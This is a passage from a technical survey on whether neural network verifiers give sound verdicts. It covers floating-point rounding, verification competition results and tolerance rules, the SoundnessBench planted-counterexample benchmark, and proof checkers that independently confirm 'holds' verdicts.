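A verifier could also analyse the program that computes the network, including its number formats and library calls. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic. In single precision, however, its value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at 15.00000286. An analysis of the exact function would miss this decrease.

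General-purpose tools for verifying C programs can already analyze floating-point arithmetic, so researchers tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 neural network programs with known correct verdicts. The programs range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about a fifth of the verdicts they gave were wrong.

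The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Some of the programs call mathematical functions, such as tanh, that the tools do not fully support. Supplying explicit code for these functions made little difference. Most of the tools improved between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark. For now, though, this approach works only for small components.

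### Disputed counterexamples in the competition

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found for the first time that some counterexamples broke the rule on one machine but not on another because of rounding. They therefore calculated the results twice, first accepting only counterexamples that broke the rule with no tolerance when they ran them, and then allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

| Tool | Incorrect results: exact | Incorrect results: with tolerance | Proofs counted: exact | Proofs counted: with tolerance |
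|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |

A more lenient check produces more incorrect results because, once the organisers accept one tool's counterexample, every other tool that reported "holds" for the same query gets an incorrect result. For each tool in the table, the rise in incorrect results equals the fall in counted proofs. α,β-CROWN and nnenum lost no proofs, and the change moved nnenum ahead of NNV into fifth place.

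SobolBox lost the most because it estimates the range of the outputs from samples and local searches, so its "holds" verdicts aren't proofs. Its developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound".

Some of the verdicts that became "incorrect" may still have been right, because a tolerance can make an input count as a counterexample even though it satisfies the property. On the small network, y never exceeds 2 on the square, so "y stays below 2.0000005" holds there. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the input (1, 0) would still count as a counterexample, and a tool with a valid proof would lose 150 points.

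Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026 in which the input must satisfy its constraints exactly and the organisers run the network with fixed software versions. If the output also breaks the rule exactly, the counterexample is correct and shows that any "holds" verdict is wrong. If the output breaks it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that reported "holds". The organisers acknowledge that their own reference run is rounded, so the compromise makes borderline cases reproducible but does not establish what the network would do in exact arithmetic.

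Under this rule, the regular track of the 2026 competition had the following numbers of incorrect results:

| Tool | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These figures count both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. The counterexample errors are much less dangerous because anyone can detect them. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Of NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect results, 86 were on the safeNLP text benchmark, as were 54 of nnenum's 58. The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no incorrect results. But a clean record is limited evidence, because a false proof is penalized only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

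### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every query in a vision transformer benchmark. No tool could find a counterexample to any of them, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound. Zhou and colleagues address this problem in SoundnessBench by planting counterexamples and hiding them from attacks, so they know the correct verdicts, which the tools aren't given.

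Training a network to get one input wrong usually makes that input easy for an attack to find. To prevent this, the researchers stop raising the wrong class's score once it leads by 0.01. They also train the network to classify recent attack attempts correctly. They keep the perturbations from the last 300 rounds of training, because training against only the newest ones made the network stop classifying the earlier ones correctly. They also include about as many queries without planted counterexamples as with them, so that a developer can't assume "violated" is always the right answer.

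The researchers tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou. When splitting on neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs for all ten properties with planted counterexamples on two networks with average pooling. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 such properties on a tanh network and two vision transformers. None of the tools gave a false proof on the fully connected networks or on the ReLU convolutional networks without pooling.

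The pooling error came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. Average pooling slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a different amount. Its developers have since fixed this. The error shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence when they share code. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how Marabou worked with an external solver, but the exact cause remained unknown.

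The 2026 competition included 60 SoundnessBench queries. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39, whereas the tools in the original study had missed most of the planted ones. Five tools each proved 14 properties, and these proofs may be correct because the benchmark also includes queries without planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result in the competition was on this benchmark, as were eight of NeuralSAT's. The organisers are considering checking future results against known answers, where a benchmark's designers have them, instead of relying on other tools to expose false proofs.

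### Proofs and independent checkers

A benchmark can reveal a bug in a verifier, but it can't show that a particular "holds" verdict is right. Proving the verifier correct would show this, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes that as close to infeasible for a mature tool. Instead, the verifier can output a proof that a much simpler program, a proof checker, can confirm. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), only the checker then has to be trustworthy.

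For "y stays below 2.5" on the square, the proof can follow the three cases that branch and bound found earlier. Each case assumes that y is at least 2.5 and derives a contradiction by adding up multiples of known inequalities:

| Case | Formula or bound for y | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 inactive | y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | ½ of x1 ≤ 1 and ½ of −x2 ≤ 1 | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
| Both active | y = 2·x1 | 2 times x1 ≤ 1 | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
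| h1 active, h2 inactive | y = x1 + x2 | x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 | 2.5 ≤ 2 |

The checker then does the following:

1. It confirms that the proof uses the right network, input set and rule.
2. It confirms that the cases cover every possibility. Here, h1 is either inactive or active, and in the second case h2 is either active or inactive.
3. It confirms the limits behind any relaxation. The first case uses the upper line for h2, which is valid because z2 lies between −2 and 2.
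4. It multiplies and adds the listed inequalities in each case and confirms that the result is impossible.

The verifier had to search for the right cases and multipliers, but the checker only does arithmetic, which it can do in exact fractions. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

The main practical problem is the size of the proofs. A proof has to cover every case, and α,β-CROWN's searches on some CIFAR-10 queries average tens of thousands of branches. Each case may also rely on many limits for individual neurons, which need proofs of their own. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that verifiers usually record these intermediate results before it is clear which ones the proof will need. Its method removes those that the final proof doesn't use. In the example above, a verifier would normally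 record limits for both z1 and z2, but the proof only uses those for z2.

Another way to save space is to prove the property for a simplified network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) splits the proof into two parts. One shows that the simplified network satisfies the property, and the other that its outputs include everything the original can produce. The prototype uses CORA to simplify the network and Marabou to produce proofs.

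Only a few verifiers can produce proofs. Marabou does so for several piecewise linear activation functions, but its original checker is part of Marabou, so it is not fully independent. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes a later checker as the first certified one for neural networks. Its developers wrote it in a language that let them both run it and prove it correct.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a logic solver that produces its own proofs. PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format that an independent checker can read. It also uses them for clause learning, the technique behind NeuralSAT. Each proof that a case is impossible identifies the splits responsible, so some of the effort spent on proofs also speeds up the search. PICID produced valid proofs in the vast majority of test cases and clearly outperformed other tools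 that give comparable proofs.

The competition organisers hope to eventually require a proof for every "holds" verdict. For deployed networks, those proofs would also have to account for rounding. The certifier from which Murray got a wrong answer was formally verified, but its correctness proof assumed that the network computes without rounding. Murray used the proof assistant Rocq to check the mathematics of his replacement, but the 2,000 lines of Python that issue the certificates are not formally verified.
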